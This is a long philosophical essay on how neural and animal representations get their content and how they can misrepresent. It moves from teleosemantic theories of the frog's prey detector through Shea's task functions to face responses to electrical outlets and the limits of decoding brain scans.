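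In 1992, Paul Pietroski invented a creature called the kimu to argue that theories like Millikan's assign the wrong contents to mental states. Kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state triggered by red. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill, perhaps to watch the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the brain state means something like "fewer snorf this way", and no state of the kimu's brain represents red. Pietroski finds this hard to believe. A kimu may never have seen a snorf, and if someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly approach them.

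Millikan accepts this consequence. She argues that a state can represent a property that doesn't cause it. Otherwise a tortoise, which can't see that a plant is nutritious, could never represent something as food. Carolyn Price, who holds a similar theory, adds that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red flowers. But watching the sunrise also seems a good enough reason, and it explains why the kimu would walk up to the flag. It is easier to accept that the frog's detector represents food, because successful snaps end with food in the frog's stomach, whereas the kimu's climb needn't bring it into contact with any snorf.

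Dretske's idea that content depends on the ability to keep learning new cues suggests another argument for "food". After experimenters repeatedly fed toads mealworms by hand, the toads began to treat the hand itself as prey. If they had learned that a hand is a sign of food, this would support "food" as the content. But the training seems to have made them more willing to hunt large moving objects in general, so they may have become less selective without learning a new sign of food.

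### The case for visible features

Karen Neander's rival theory, which she defends in *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), bases the content of sensory representations on the function of the system that produces them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks that sensory systems have "response functions". A system responds to something when that thing causes it to do something else. If selection favoured a visual system because it went into a certain state in response to red, the system has the function of responding to red in this way, and the state represents red.

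Selection can favour only dispositions that a system has. The frog's visual system responds to a combination of visible features, which Neander describes roughly as being small, dark and moving. It doesn't respond to nutritional value, since an inedible object that looked and moved like a fly would set off the same state. So selection can't have favoured the visual system for responding to nutritional value, and the state doesn't represent food. Selection favoured the response because small, dark, moving things were often nutritious, but on Neander's theory their nutritional value is not part of the content.

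This avoids the problem of the infected fly, because the frog's visual system has never been able to respond to the absence of a disease. It also gives a different result for the kimu, namely that its brain state represents red.

The visual system also responds to light on the retina, so Neander adds a second condition to explain why the state represents the thing rather than the light. Selection favoured responding to the light because this was a means of responding to the thing, not the other way round.

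Neander applies the second condition only to contents that have passed the first, and "food" has not. So on her account, this reasoning can't be extended to food by saying that responding to small, dark, moving things was a means of responding to food. Her argument therefore depends on the claim that a visual system responds only to properties that make a causal difference to it.

She also argues that visible features are the right kind of content for explaining how a frog sees. Standard theories of vision hold that the brain represents the visible surfaces of objects before it represents properties that are not visible. If the frog's visual state represented only "food", the earlier stage would be missing. Ewert's experiments seem to support her. They explain how a toad recognises prey by showing how its cells respond to the shape and movement of pieces of cardboard. If the T5.2 cells represent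 food, all their responses to the cardboard were false.

However, physiologists also talk about prey. Ewert writes that a strip moving lengthways signals "prey", and he calls the T5.2 cells "prey-selective". A supporter of Millikan can accept all of Ewert's findings about shape and movement as an account of how the toad detects food. On that view, the experiments show which features the visual system uses, but not which of its responses are correct.

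According to Neander's theory, a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet has correctly represented something small, dark and moving, even though the pellet isn't food. Her theory still allows error, as when a frog with a damaged thalamus snaps at a hand. It might also allow error in a healthy eye. Lettvin and colleagues found that a convexity detector responds to the corner of a square wider than its whole receptive field. This response is false if it means "something small, dark and moving", because the square isn't small, but correct if it means "a dark, sharply curved edge". To decide between these readings, we would need to know which features of prey explain why selection favoured the response.

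### Can selection choose between contents?

Jerry Fodor devised a teleological theory but soon rejected it and became one of the approach's most persistent critics. He argued in 1990 that natural selection cannot distinguish between things that always occur together. Suppose that all the flies in the frog's ancestral habitat, and only the flies, were small, dark, moving things. Snapping at flies and snapping at small, dark, moving things would then have been equally beneficial. One could say that the frog's visual system has the function of detecting flies, or of detecting small, dark, moving things. Whether the pellet causes an error would depend on which description one chose, but teleosemantics was supposed to make error independent of such choices.

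The standard reply is that selection depends on causes. A heart's pumping and thumping always occur together, but only the pumping explains why hearts were selected. This rules out many possible contents for the frog's detector. If all the flies in the frog's past had had striped bodies, but the stripes had affected neither the frog's eye nor its digestion, "striped thing" would not be a candidate.

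But the reply doesn't settle whether the detector represents "food" or "something small, dark and moving", because both properties help explain why the visual system spread. Neander pointed out this problem in 1995 with the example of an antelope gene that changes the shape of the animal's haemoglobin. The change increases oxygen uptake, which lets the antelope move to higher ground, where it finds better pasture and becomes healthier. Each of these effects helped selection favour the altered haemoglobin, so all of them seem to belong to its function. Likewise, the frog's visual system responds to something small, dark and moving, which helps the frog catch it, which feeds the frog. This difficulty would remain even if many small, dark, moving things in the frog's habitat had been inedible.

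Nicholas Agar combines the two properties, so that the content is "small, dark, moving food" and a response to the pellet would be an error. Millikan instead chooses only the condition that explains the consumers' success, and Neander chooses only the cause that the producer has the function of responding to. Each theory gives a definite answer, so Fodor has not shown that a teleological theory must leave the frog's content undecided. But the answers differ, and we need more than the history of selection to choose between them.

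Fodor later supported the objection with an example of properties that cannot occur apart. Every closed figure with three straight sides has three angles, yet we seem able to think of it as three-sided without thinking of it as three-angled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that if the two properties have exactly the same effects, they may be a single property that we represent in two ways, and if they have different effects, they can play different roles in selection. The effects differ in the frog's case, because an object's size and darkness affect the retina, while its nutritional value affects the rest of the body after the frog swallows it.

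Others accept that the content of the frog's prey detector is indeterminate. Dennett sees no problem with this, and Papineau thinks content is indeterminate in any animal that lacks separate beliefs and desires. It isn't obvious that frogs lack these entirely, since some of their states carry information and others motivate behavior.

### Do the differences matter to a frog?

Piccinini thinks that a neural representation needs only enough content to guide behaviour, not fully determinate content like a sentence's. We can label the frog's state "fly", "food" or "small dark moving entity", and the choice doesn't matter as long as all the labels apply to the same things in the frog's natural habitat. He makes a similar point about the word "jade", which applies to two chemically different minerals. Before modern chemistry, nobody knew there were two, and people used the word for both without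 having to choose between them.

This is a reasonable account of what a frog needs while it hunts flies, but ignoring differences that never show up in the frog's habitat leaves open whether its response to a pellet is an error. If the labels apply to the same things in the habitat, the same responses there count as errors under each label. The labels can differ only over things from outside the habitat, such as an experimenter's pellet. Jade is a poor comparison because people had already come across both minerals. The pellet is more like a new green stone, and people's agreement about the old stones does not determine whether the new one is jade.

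The labels probably don't apply to the same things even in the frog's habitat. A still fly is food but isn't moving, and Lettvin and colleagues report that even starving frogs ignore such food. A seed blowing past may be small, dark and moving but useless to a frog. If so, the labels don't meet Piccinini's condition for treating the choice between them as unimportant.

He also says that neuroscientists can discover what a neuron represents by finding what it responds to most under good conditions. For the toad's T5.2 cells, this seems to be a certain combination of shape and movement, which an inedible object can have. That would favour an answer like Neander's, on which the cells' response to a pellet with that shape and movement would be correct.

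Another part of Piccinini's theory might determine whether the frog misrepresents the pellet. He holds that a representation predicts what its target will do and how it will appear, and that an animal misrepresents something when another representation available to it would have made better predictions. If someone sees a horse on a dark night and represents it as a cow, they will expect it to moo. When it neighs instead, their brain should switch to its representation of a horse.

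To apply this to the frog, we need to know what its visual state predicts. If it predicts only how the target will look and move, the pellet may fit well enough. If it also predicts how the target will taste or feel in the mouth, the pellet will not fit. The state is then false, provided the frog has a better representation available, perhaps one for inedible things. Toads stop responding to a dummy they see repeatedly, and they can respond again if its shape changes. This shows that they can tell worm-like objects apart, but not that they had predicted food, because an animal may stop responding to something just because it has become familiar.

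## How does the task determine what a response represents?

Whether a frog's response to a pellet is a mistake seems to depend on whether the response's function is to get the frog fed or to aim the tongue at small moving things. Neuroscientists often reason about such functions without discussing evolution, by asking what task an animal is performing and what it needs to detect to succeed.

When a rat runs through a maze to find food, some of its neural activity may carry detailed information about the texture of the walls. Baker and colleagues point out that texture generally makes no difference to finding a way through, so the information is useless for this task. If the rat starts looking for a good place to climb out, the same information becomes useful, even if neither the neural activity nor its relation to the walls changes.

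This suggests that, of the many things a response carries information about, its content is the one the system needs to detect for its task. The response may match something else better, so it can occur when the thing it represents is absent, and it is then false. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) quotes Daniel Dennett's 1978 claim that the content of a physical state must be "a function of its function in the system".

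Relevance to the task isn't enough to make something part of a response's content, though. A robot crossing rough ground could represent the texture of the ground and adjust its steps. Engineers could instead give it legs that cope with many textures. Texture would still affect the task, but the robot wouldn't need to represent it.

### Information, usability and use

Baker and colleagues sort the ways in which researchers use the word "representation" into three levels:

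- Representations as information: an internal state represents anything it carries information about.
- Representations as usable: the state could also help the system to achieve its goals, because the information is relevant to them, or because other parts of the system could read it.
- Representations as used: the state actually affects what the system does.

They don't rank the levels, since each suits different research. At a conference in 2024, they asked visitors to their poster which level matched the visitors' own thinking about representations and which matched their use of the word in publications. Some visitors chose a higher level for their thinking than for their publications, but nobody chose a lower one. The poll was small and informal, but it suggests that some researchers believe more about the representations they study than their published work claims.

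To explain how a response can be wrong, we need to consider whether the information it carries is usable. Suppose someone puts on prism glasses that flip the image entering their eyes, and reaches to the left for a cup that is on the right. We would naturally say that their visual system misrepresents where the cup is. But their neural activity carries as much information about the cup's location as it would without the glasses, so someone who considers only information has no reason to call this an error.

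The same goes for the outlet, if we imagine that it produces the same activity in the FFA as a face does. Baker and colleagues allow for error by adding a hypothesis about the task, such as identifying other people. Faces matter for that task and outlets don't, so the content is "face" rather than "face or face-like object", and the response misrepresents the outlet. This conclusion depends entirely on the hypothesis about the task. Baker and colleagues offer it only as a possible explanation of such errors, and don't claim to have shown that the FFA's activity is for identifying people.

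At the level of use, researchers start from a particular failure and look for the state that caused it. If a hand closes on empty space, they look for a state that affected the hand as if something solid were there.

In *What are representations for?*, Cao (2022) separates four things that people call representations: a person's thoughts and experiences; patterns of neural activity that vary with something of interest; signals that carry information for a user or play a similar role; and schemes that map contents onto physical states. The FFA's response to faces is clearly a pattern of neural activity of this kind, but calling its response to an outlet an error requires treating that response as a signal with a role. Cao suggests that this notion of a signal might connect facts about the brain's wiring with facts about behaviour. She thinks that theories such as Dretske's and Shea's differ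 mainly in what they mean by "function". She also holds that some useful biological processes involve no representation, so being useful would not by itself make the FFA's activity a representation.

### Shea's task functions

In the outlet example, the researcher supplies the task, but Shea wants the task to be a fact about the system itself. His theory concerns the outcomes a system produces, such as touching a target or catching a fly. An outcome has to meet two requirements to count as one of the system's "task functions".

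One requirement is robustness, which means that the system must produce the outcome in response to a range of inputs and in a range of relevant external conditions. Touching a target meets this requirement, because even if experimenters secretly move the target while a person's eyes are moving, the person's hand changes course and reaches it. A ball that constantly shakes itself would reach the bottom of a shallow crater from many starting points, but this isn't a robust outcome in Shea's sense because the ball isn't sensitive to any input.

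The other requirement is that something has systematically stabilised the outcome. This can happen in three ways:

- Natural selection: producing the outcome contributed directly to the evolutionary success of systems of this kind.
- Learning: producing the outcome contributed, through feedback, to the system's disposition to produce it.
- Survival: the system is an organism, and producing the outcome contributed directly to keeping it alive.

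The bacterium *E. coli* shows how survival can help give a behaviour its function. It swims in a straight line until it detects a rising concentration of a harmful chemical, then tumbles and sets off in a random new direction. Getting away from such chemicals has helped keep this individual alive, which partly explains why it is still there to tumble. Shea limits this condition to organisms because of cases like a leaking gas hose that poisons everyone who comes to mend it. The leak persists because it poisons people, but poisoning people is not its function.

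The word "directly" excludes many other effects. When a macaque reaches for a grape, moving its arm and getting the grape both help to explain why it keeps reaching, but only getting the grape does so directly. Shea also counts outcomes a designer intended a system to produce, but he sets these aside when explaining where content originally comes from.

Task functions are outcomes, and the theory still has to link them to the content of an internal state. A state R carries correlational information about a condition C if

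P(C|R) ≠ P(C),

which is much less strict than Dretske's requirement that R make C certain. The system can exploit the correlation if, throughout some region, R raises the probability of C for a single underlying reason, or lowers it for a single underlying reason. R then represents C if this correlation plays an unmediated role in explaining how the system performs its task functions, through an algorithm that R and the system's other components carry out. Explaining how it performs them means explaining how the outcomes came to be stable, how the system produces them robustly, or both. Shea offers this as a sufficient condition for content, and has a separate account for states that work more like maps.

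The frog example shows what "unmediated" means. The state that makes the frog snap correlates with both small dark things and nutritious insects. The first correlation explains how the state helped frogs get food only if we add that small dark things were often nutritious insects. The second explains this without the addition. According to Shea, the state therefore represents a fly or a flying nutritious object, and the system is too simple for anything about it to settle which. Either way, the response to the pellet is false. Millikan reaches the same verdict, but Shea doesn't have to identify a consumer. He considers this an advantage because brain activity runs along parallel routes and loops back, so it is often hard to find a single system that uses a given state.

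### A robot that looks for power

Shea illustrates his theory with an imaginary robot that moves along a line until it reaches a power source. One internal state, *r*, correlates with the robot's position, and another, *t*, correlates with the position of the power source. At first *t* varies at random from one outing to the next, but its value is fixed once the robot recharges. The robot computes a third state, δ = *t* − *r*, which correlates with its distance from the power source. This determines a fourth state, *a*, which controls the robot's velocity.

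Suppose the power source is at the 70-centimetre mark and the robot is at 40. Then *t* is 70, *r* is 40 and δ is 30, so the robot drives forward until δ reaches zero. Now suppose a fault makes *r* 10 too high. The robot will stop when *r* is 70, but it will be at the 60-centimetre mark and won't be able to recharge. The false content "the robot is at 70" explains why it stopped, because stopping would have been right if the robot had been at 70.

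If a lamp stands at one end of the workbench, *r* also correlates with the brightness of the light at the robot's position. But brightness helps explain how the robot finds power only if we add that the light dims along the bench, so *r* represents position and not brightness.

Shea also suggests a practical test, which is to consider how often the system would succeed if the correlation between a state and some condition were stronger or weaker and everything else stayed the same. The condition whose correlation makes the most difference is a good candidate for the content. A closer match between *r* and position would help the robot more than a closer match between *r* and brightness, because brightness is itself an imperfect guide to position. The test is fallible, and it applies only to natural properties. Without that restriction, the best candidate for the content of *r* would be something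 like "the robot is at 70 and nothing anywhere in the system is going wrong".

### One response and three tasks

In the earlier example, a person looks at 1,000 things, and a response occurs to all 100 faces and all 20 face-like objects, but to none of the other 880 things. The task can change while the response and its causes stay exactly the same.

Suppose first that the task is to recognise people. A later stage of processing compares whatever triggered the response with remembered faces, so that the person can greet a friend or avoid an enemy. The comparison can succeed only if there is a face to compare. The response's correlation with faces explains success at the task, so its content is "face", and the 20 responses to face-like objects are false.

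The task of an early stage might instead be to flag possible people for a slower stage to check. The early stage then succeeds if it flags everything, including any outlet, that can't be ruled out as a face at first glance. The content is then "possible face", and all 120 responses are correct.

"Possible" needs a standard that doesn't depend on the response, or the flag could never be wrong. The standard could come from how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing a person is 20 times as bad as making an unnecessary check, a thing is worth checking when the chance that it is a person is above about 5%. Five in six of the things flagged here are faces, so if the early stage can't tell the faces from the other things, all the flags are justified. But if the response also occurred to round clocks, and the early stage could easily have ruled them out, flagging a clock would be an error.

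Finally, suppose the person is a volunteer in an experiment who earns money by pressing a key whenever something looks like a face. The volunteer earns money for pressing the key at an outlet as well as at a person, so the content of the neural response is "face-like thing". A real face is also face-like, so again none of the 120 responses is an error.

| Task | Content | Face | Face-like outlet | Plain cup, through random firing |
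|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise people | "Face" | Correct | Error | Error |
| Flag possible people | "Possible face" | Correct | Correct | Error |
| Report anything face-like | "Face-like thing" | Correct | Correct | Error |

Apart from the random firing, the response carries the same information in all three cases, and its mutual information is still higher for the broader category. What the response represents also depends on the task, so it can represent the content with which it has less mutual information.

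The verdict on flagging is less secure than the table suggests, because checking is usually a step towards recognising someone. If the checks helped only when a person was really there, the flag's correlation with people would explain that benefit directly, while its correlation with possible people would explain it only if we added that possible people are often real. The flag would then mean "face" by Shea's standard, and flagging the outlet would be an error. It could mean "possible face" only if selection or learning had stabilised the checking of possible people as an outcome in its own right. One could also treat the flag as a command, "check this", which would not describe the outlet.

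### The face or the light it reflects

Theories based on information alone tend to imply that a response represents the pattern of light reaching the eye rather than the face reflecting it, and the outlet does produce a face-like pattern.

If the task is something like recognising people, there is more reason to say that the response represents a face than a pattern of light. The response's correlation with faces directly helps to explain how someone recognises people. Its correlation with the pattern of light helps only if we add that such patterns usually come from faces. For Shea, a stronger correlation doesn't take priority over a weaker one that explains success more directly. His practical test gives the same result in the example, because the response already matches the face-like pattern perfectly and this match cannot improve, while a perfect match with faces would remove all 20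 failures.

Neuroscientists' interest in behaviour may also explain why they usually say that a neuron represents an object and not the light reflected from it. A neuron in the visual cortex fires because of the neurons that feed into it, the chemistry of the cell, the signal from the eye and the object in view. According to Chirimuuta, in *Evaluating Neural Representations*, cognitive neuroscientists want to explain how brain activity makes intelligent action possible, and for that purpose the most relevant of these causes is the object that matters to behaviour. She compares this with explaining a warbler's migration. A change in hormones triggers the flight on a certain day, but the availability of food at the destination explains why warblers migrate at all. Chirimuuta explains what scientists gain by talking about representations but leaves open whether the brain really contains any.

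The argument that a response represents a face rather than the light may also support the view that it represents a person rather than a face. If the task is to recognise people, a correlation with faces explains success only because faces belong to people. A response to a shop mannequin would then be as false as a response to an outlet. Responses to photographs of faces, which most experiments on face cells use, would seem to be false too. One could reply that recognising friends in photographs is one of the tasks people's face responses serve, because people have learned to do it and benefit from it. This reply is less convincing for a macaque that sees photographs only in a laboratory.

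### Broad and narrow descriptions of a task

Getting through a maze is one way of finding food, and finding food is one way of staying alive. If the rat's task is to find food, wall texture may be relevant after all, because the rat might climb out and find food elsewhere. Learning a maze is a different task from getting through it once, and may require information about the layout that the rat doesn't need for a single run. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that their notion of a usable representation gives no way to determine which task, or which description of it, is the right one.

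In the extreme case, the task is to form a representation that could be used for any task. Some machine learning researchers try to build representations like this, which keep as much of the input as possible in a form that suits many purposes. But if every possible task counts, outlets will matter for at least one of them, and "face or face-like object" will be as good a content as "face". Avoiding this would require a principled way to decide which tasks belong in the set. Baker and colleagues say that a comprehensive theory of such sets of tasks is still an open challenge.

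Many disagreements about the task, however, don't affect whether the response to the outlet is an error. A response to a dog's face is an error if the task is to identify people, but correct if the task is to notice animals that might approach or attack. The two tasks imply different contents, but the response to the outlet is false under both because the outlet is neither a person nor an animal. It would no longer be false only if the outlet itself could contribute to success, as it does when someone is paid to report anything face-like.

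Shea limits the choice of task to outcomes that appear in a causal explanation of why the behaviour became stable. This excludes very broad outcomes, such as promoting survival and reproduction, because saying that a frog's snapping promoted them does not explain how it did so. It also excludes very narrow outcomes, such as moving the tongue, because they were beneficial only by leading to something else.

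Even so, one system can have task functions that conflict. A rat can learn to press a lever that sends a current to the reward centres of its brain. Learning has stabilised this outcome, so it counts as a task function, although it doesn't help the rat survive and is an evolutionary disadvantage. Shea thinks that content explains less in marginal cases like this, but he accepts that they involve genuine content. A person who photographs face-like objects might be in a similar position. If praise for the pictures taught them to spot such objects, then a face response to an electrical outlet would be a failure at detecting faces but a success at finding things that look like them.

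### One response and several users

Baker and colleagues call whatever performs a task with the help of a representation the "user" of that representation. The user may be the whole animal, a part of its brain, or someone outside the animal, and it need not understand anything.

Some birds pretend to be injured to lead a predator away from their young. The predator represents the bird as injured prey, and the bird uses this representation to protect its young. The representation is useful to the bird because it is false. The bird's use doesn't change what the predator's state represents, because it works only while the predator keeps using that state to find prey.

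In other cases, a new user does change the content. Baker and colleagues give the example of an infant whose discomfort leads it to cry. The internal state may represent the infant's own condition when the infant is considered alone, but it represents a need for help when the infant and parent are considered as one system.

The classifier that Wardle and colleagues trained on FFA activity also used that activity from outside the brain. One of its tasks was to distinguish face-like objects from ordinary ones, and the activity produced by a face-like outlet suited that task. But this does not make the activity correct for the brain, which may use it for something else.

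Shea describes several cases in which one signal has two contents because it has two users. When a chicken sees a predator, it gives a call that warns other chickens. The call also signals to the predator that it has been seen and that a chase would probably fail. Similarly, within a single animal, the brain can send a copy of a motor command to the senses. The muscles receive an instruction to move, and the senses receive information that the animal is moving.

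If face responses work like this, the response to an outlet could be true and false at once. Suppose one later stage uses the response to identify people, while another uses it to describe the shapes in view. Its content might be "face" for the first stage, which is false of the outlet, and "two dark shapes above a third" for the second, which is true.

But a response with two uses may still have only one content. People can compare the number of tones they hear with the number of objects they see, and there is evidence that a single brain system tracks both. Shea thinks its activity represents simply number, rather than number of tones for one use and number of objects for the other, because a common content better explains how people can compare across the senses. By the same reasoning, if many parts of the brain use the same face response for different purposes, a content that suits all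 of them might explain more than a separate content for each. That content could be a visual feature that faces and outlets share.

Shea expects perceptual systems in complex animals to represent visual features such as shape as a step towards representing categories of object. His theory therefore doesn't imply that every neuron involved in recognising people represents a face. For example, an early response might correctly represent an arrangement of dark spots even if a later one wrongly represents a face.

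### Visual cortex and reading

A response can also acquire a new task. Writing is only a few thousand years old, yet literate people have a region of the visual cortex, the visual word form area, that responds to written words. Baker and colleagues describe the idea that this region evolved to represent faces and objects, and that learning to read gave it a new use.

Suppose that some neurons originally responded where the edge of one object meets the edge of another, which can look like the letter T. A printed page has no such objects, so judged by the original task, their response to the letter would be false. But the same response is correct when it helps a fluent reader identify a word. Baker and colleagues say that using a representation for something new is not necessarily misusing it. They compare it to using distance along a line to represent time when scheduling a meeting.

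On Shea's theory, the new content can arise within a few years, without evolution, because feedback from a teacher, or from getting the meaning of a sentence right, can stabilise reading as an outcome. Stabilisation comes in degrees, so there is no exact point at which a child's response to a T stops being an error about edges and becomes a correct response to a letter. The old use may also continue, in which case the response has two contents.

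Face responses could change in the same way. When a message ends with a colon and a bracket, seeing a smiling face in the marks helps the reader understand that the writer is joking. If the reader has learned to rely on this, the response to the marks serves a task, even though no real face is there. Few people get a comparable benefit from seeing a face in an electrical outlet.

### Does anything settle which task counts?

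Baker and colleagues are pluralists about these questions. They think people who describe an animal's task differently can attribute different contents to its brain without contradicting each other, because each is explaining a different achievement. The scientist who thinks a neuron represents snakes could be right if the task is avoiding danger, and the one who thinks it represents long, thin objects could be right if the task is describing the scene. The response to a garden hose would be an error relative to the first task and correct relative to the second, and there would be nothing further to discover about whether it was an error.

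This fits the way laboratories work, since variation that one team discards as noise may be what another team studies. But without some limit on the choice of task, pluralism makes errors too easy to remove, because a researcher can nearly always think of a task at which a response succeeds. Suppose an outlet in a dark hallway startles someone because it looks like a face. The content "face-like thing" would make their response correct, but it wouldn't explain why they were startled. To explain that, we need a task that their visual system was actually performing. Baker and colleagues partly accept this limit when they say that scientists have to understand an organism's representations through the tasks it typically uses them for. Richmond, who co-wrote the review, argues more generally that philosophers should ask what talk of representation contributes to science before they ask what representation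 is.

Shea thinks that history determines more about content than pluralists allow. There are facts about which outcomes selection, learning or survival stabilised, and about which correlations explain how that happened. People's interests may determine whether they explain behaviour in terms of content, but not what the content is.

For faces, Shea's theory also offers an answer to the worry that brain connections strengthened by mere exposure might have no function. Human infants prefer to look at faces, which allows them to learn the patterns that distinguish one person from another. Shea argues that if an infant learns to track a particular person without being rewarded for it, the new response still has the function of tracking that person, because the mechanism that produced it plausibly evolved to track other humans by their faces. Classical conditioning, by contrast, is so general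 that we can say only that a newly learned association should track something useful.

If this is right, history supports the view that the task of human face responses is to recognise people rather than to report anything face-like. It is less clear that history supports recognising people over flagging possible people. Our ancestors could have benefited both from noticing a possible person quickly and from knowing who it was, and selection could have stabilised each separately. The claim about what the learning mechanism evolved to do is also only plausible, as Shea says, and no recording from a living brain could confirm it.

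A theory based only on present facts about a system would avoid that problem. Hacohen's *What Are Neural Representations?* (2022) accepts the common view that to represent something is to have the function of tracking it, but understands functions in Cummins's way, as contributions to what a system can do now. Neuroscientists can investigate such contributions directly. But Cummins's functions depend on which ability a researcher wants to explain, so the choice of task would again help determine what a response represents.

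Shea argues that counting only abilities that would help the animal survive still leaves far too many to choose from, because almost any outcome would help an animal in some circumstances. Only a limited number of outcomes have actually done so.

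## Does it matter whether the brain can use the response, or does use it?

The signals that leave the eye carry information about which object a person is looking at, because they are the brain's only visual evidence. An analyst with a sophisticated enough program could identify a cat from these signals, but a brain area that received them would need to do a great deal of further processing to identify it. Even when a brain area could easily extract information from its inputs, it may not do so.

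If the content of a response depends on a task, the system has to use the response in performing that task. It is harder to find out whether the system does this than whether an analyst, or a later part of the brain, could decode the relevant information. Baker and colleagues draw a roughly similar distinction between information (an analyst can decode it), usability (a later part of the brain could decode it) and use (the system uses the response). Usability depends on what the later part can do. Baker and colleagues compare the eye's output with an encrypted file, which represents its original contents only for someone who has the key and the means to apply it.

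Neuroscientists usually use a linear decoder to estimate what the brain could read from a neural response. The decoder gives each neuron's activity a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total passes a threshold. A neuron does something similar with its inputs, so researchers often call information "explicit" if one such step can extract it. An object's identity is not explicit in the eye's output but becomes explicit further into the visual system. The stages in between can't add information about the object, but they can put the information already there into a form that later stages can use.

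### Two neurons and an outlet

A limit on decoding can create an error, as in an imaginary example with two neurons. One kind of face makes neuron A fire 10 times a second and neuron B 2 times, and another kind does the reverse. An electrical outlet that looks like a face makes both fire 6 times a second.

| | Neuron A | Neuron B | Total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face turned left | 10 | 2 | 12 | 8 |
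| Face turned right | 2 | 10 | 12 | 8 |
| Face-like outlet | 6 | 6 | 12 | 0 |

The three patterns are all different, so the pair of neurons carries everything one needs to tell the outlet from the faces. But suppose that a later stage is a linear decoder with weights *v* and *w* and threshold *θ*, and that it accepts both faces:

10*v* + 2*w* ≥ *θ*
2*v* + 10*w* ≥ *θ*

Adding the two lines and halving the result gives

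6*v* + 6*w* ≥ *θ*,

which means that the decoder also accepts the outlet. This is true whatever the weights are. The outlet's pattern lies exactly halfway between the patterns for the two faces, and no straight boundary can have both ends of a line on one side and the middle on the other. The decoder could reject the outlet only by rejecting at least one of the faces, for example by ignoring neuron B and requiring neuron A to fire more than 8 times a second.

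The rule "accept if the difference is above 4" gets all three right. It isn't linear, but a brain could follow it in two steps. One cell would fire if A exceeded B by more than 4, another would fire if B exceeded A by more than 4, and a third would fire if either of them did.

Baker and colleagues make the same point with a picture of two groups of neural patterns that a curved boundary could separate but a straight one can't. Even the best linear decoder makes mistakes, which they say one may consider misrepresentations. These mistakes don't come from noise or a lack of information. Similarly, outlets and faces produce different activity in the FFA, but later stages of the brain may not be able to use a difference that an analyst can detect.

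The brain also doesn't necessarily make a mistake whenever a linear decoder does. Baker and colleagues note that the linear assumption may be too strict, since single neurons can combine their inputs in nonlinear ways. It may also be too generous, because each neuron receives connections from only a few of the others, whereas an analyst's decoder can weight every recorded neuron.

### The response or its reader

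Suppose the later stage really is linear, and so treats the outlet as a face. We could remove the error by replacing the linear stage with the difference rule. We could also keep the linear stage and change the two neurons so that each fires only twice a second in response to the outlet. With equal weights and a threshold of 10, the faces' total of 12 would still exceed the threshold, but the outlet's total of 4 would not. Since either change is enough, the error depends on the combination of the neurons' response and the rule the later stage applies to it.

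Theories of content nevertheless differ over which state is false. On Millikan's theory, if the reader's job is to start the process of recognising someone, (6,6) has the content "face", as the patterns for faces do, and is false. On Neander's theory, the content depends on the producer. If the two neurons have the function of responding in one way to the visible features of faces and in another way to those of outlets, (6,6) is correct, and the first false state is the reader's output.

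The example also shows why it can be a mistake to ask what a single neuron represents. Neuron A fires 10 times a second for one face and twice for the other. Its average for faces is 6, the same as its rate for the outlet, so its face selectivity index is 0. Neuron B's index is also 0. Anyone who recorded from these neurons one at a time would conclude that neither prefers faces to outlets. Averaging over the pair doesn't help, because their total is always 12. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, explain that this is why researchers look for patterns in brain scans and don't just measure how active a region is. In 2001, for example, Haxby and colleagues could tell from patterns in the visual cortex whether people were looking at faces, even after excluding the FFA from the analysis.

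If the reader follows the difference rule, only the pattern across both neurons can be true or false. A rate of 6 in neuron A is part of a "face" pattern if neuron B is silent, but not if neuron B also fires 6 times a second. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* discusses Shea's suggestion that a vehicle may be a set of points in the space of possible patterns. Applied here, the vehicle for "face" would be the set of all pairs of rates that differ by more than 4. But a different reader might receive input only from neuron A and use it to tell which way a face is turned. For that reader, a rate in neuron A could have a content of its own.

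### What a successful classifier shows

Researchers who decode brain activity usually train a classifier on part of their data, with a label for each pattern, and test it on the rest. If it succeeds, they often conclude that the brain area represents whatever the labels stand for. Ritchie and colleagues call this the "decoder's dictum" and argue that it is false. They say that even if content depends partly or wholly on information, we seldom know which information a classifier uses, so we can't assume that the brain uses it too.

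Their main example is the primary visual cortex, where scientists know a good deal about how neurons represent the orientation of lines. Classifiers can tell from brain scans which way the lines on a screen are tilted. It is puzzling that they can. Each point in a typical scan covers more than 2 millimetres in each direction, which is coarser than the columns of cells that respond to particular orientations. Several explanations are possible:

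- Each point may happen to include slightly more cells for one orientation than for another.
- The layout of the brain's map of the visual field may favour some orientations in some places.
- The classifier may be detecting activity produced by the edges of the picture.

On any of these explanations, the classifier gets the right answer from something other than the code the neurons use. Motion gives an even odder result, because classifiers decode it better from the primary visual cortex, where fewer than half the neurons are sensitive to motion, than from the middle temporal area (MT), where most neurons signal its direction.

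Ritchie and colleagues compare this kind of research with building devices that let people move a cursor or an artificial limb with their brain activity. The engineers need a decoder that works, and they don't claim the brain decodes its own activity the same way.

In *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, Gessell, Geib and De Brigard raise the objection that bears most directly on error. They imagine a neuroscientist who scans people looking at living and non-living things and trains a classifier to tell the two apart. A colleague later finds the scans and the pictures but not the labels. All the living things in the pictures happen to be small and all the non-living things large, so she assumes the experiment was about size. She trains a classifier to tell small things from large ones, and it works equally well on the same patterns. Nothing in the data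 shows whether a pattern represents living things or small things.

Gessell and colleagues then add two misclassified pictures. The first classifier labels the pattern for a large cow "non-living". The first neuroscientist would call this a misrepresentation, because a cow is alive. But the second classifier would label the same pattern "large". Gessell and colleagues describe this as a rival error, in which something that should have been "small" is taken for "large". Their case seems stronger than that, because a cow is large, so the pattern is correct if it represents size. The other picture shows a building whose façade looks like a living thing, and its pattern gets the label "small", or equally "living". A building is neither, so the pattern would be wrong on either reading, but the error would be different on each.

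The obvious reply is to run another experiment that includes large animals and small tools. Gessell and colleagues agree that this is best in practice, but think there could always be a further category that nobody had thought to separate. For example, Haxby and colleagues' 2001 study reported patterns for bottles, among other things, in a region where Konkle and Oliva later found patterns that depend on whether an object is smaller or larger than a person. The earlier pattern might therefore mean "bottle" or "bottle smaller than me". This difficulty is a version of the disjunction problem, which also arises for recordings from single neurons. Gessell and colleagues show that classifiers don't solve it.

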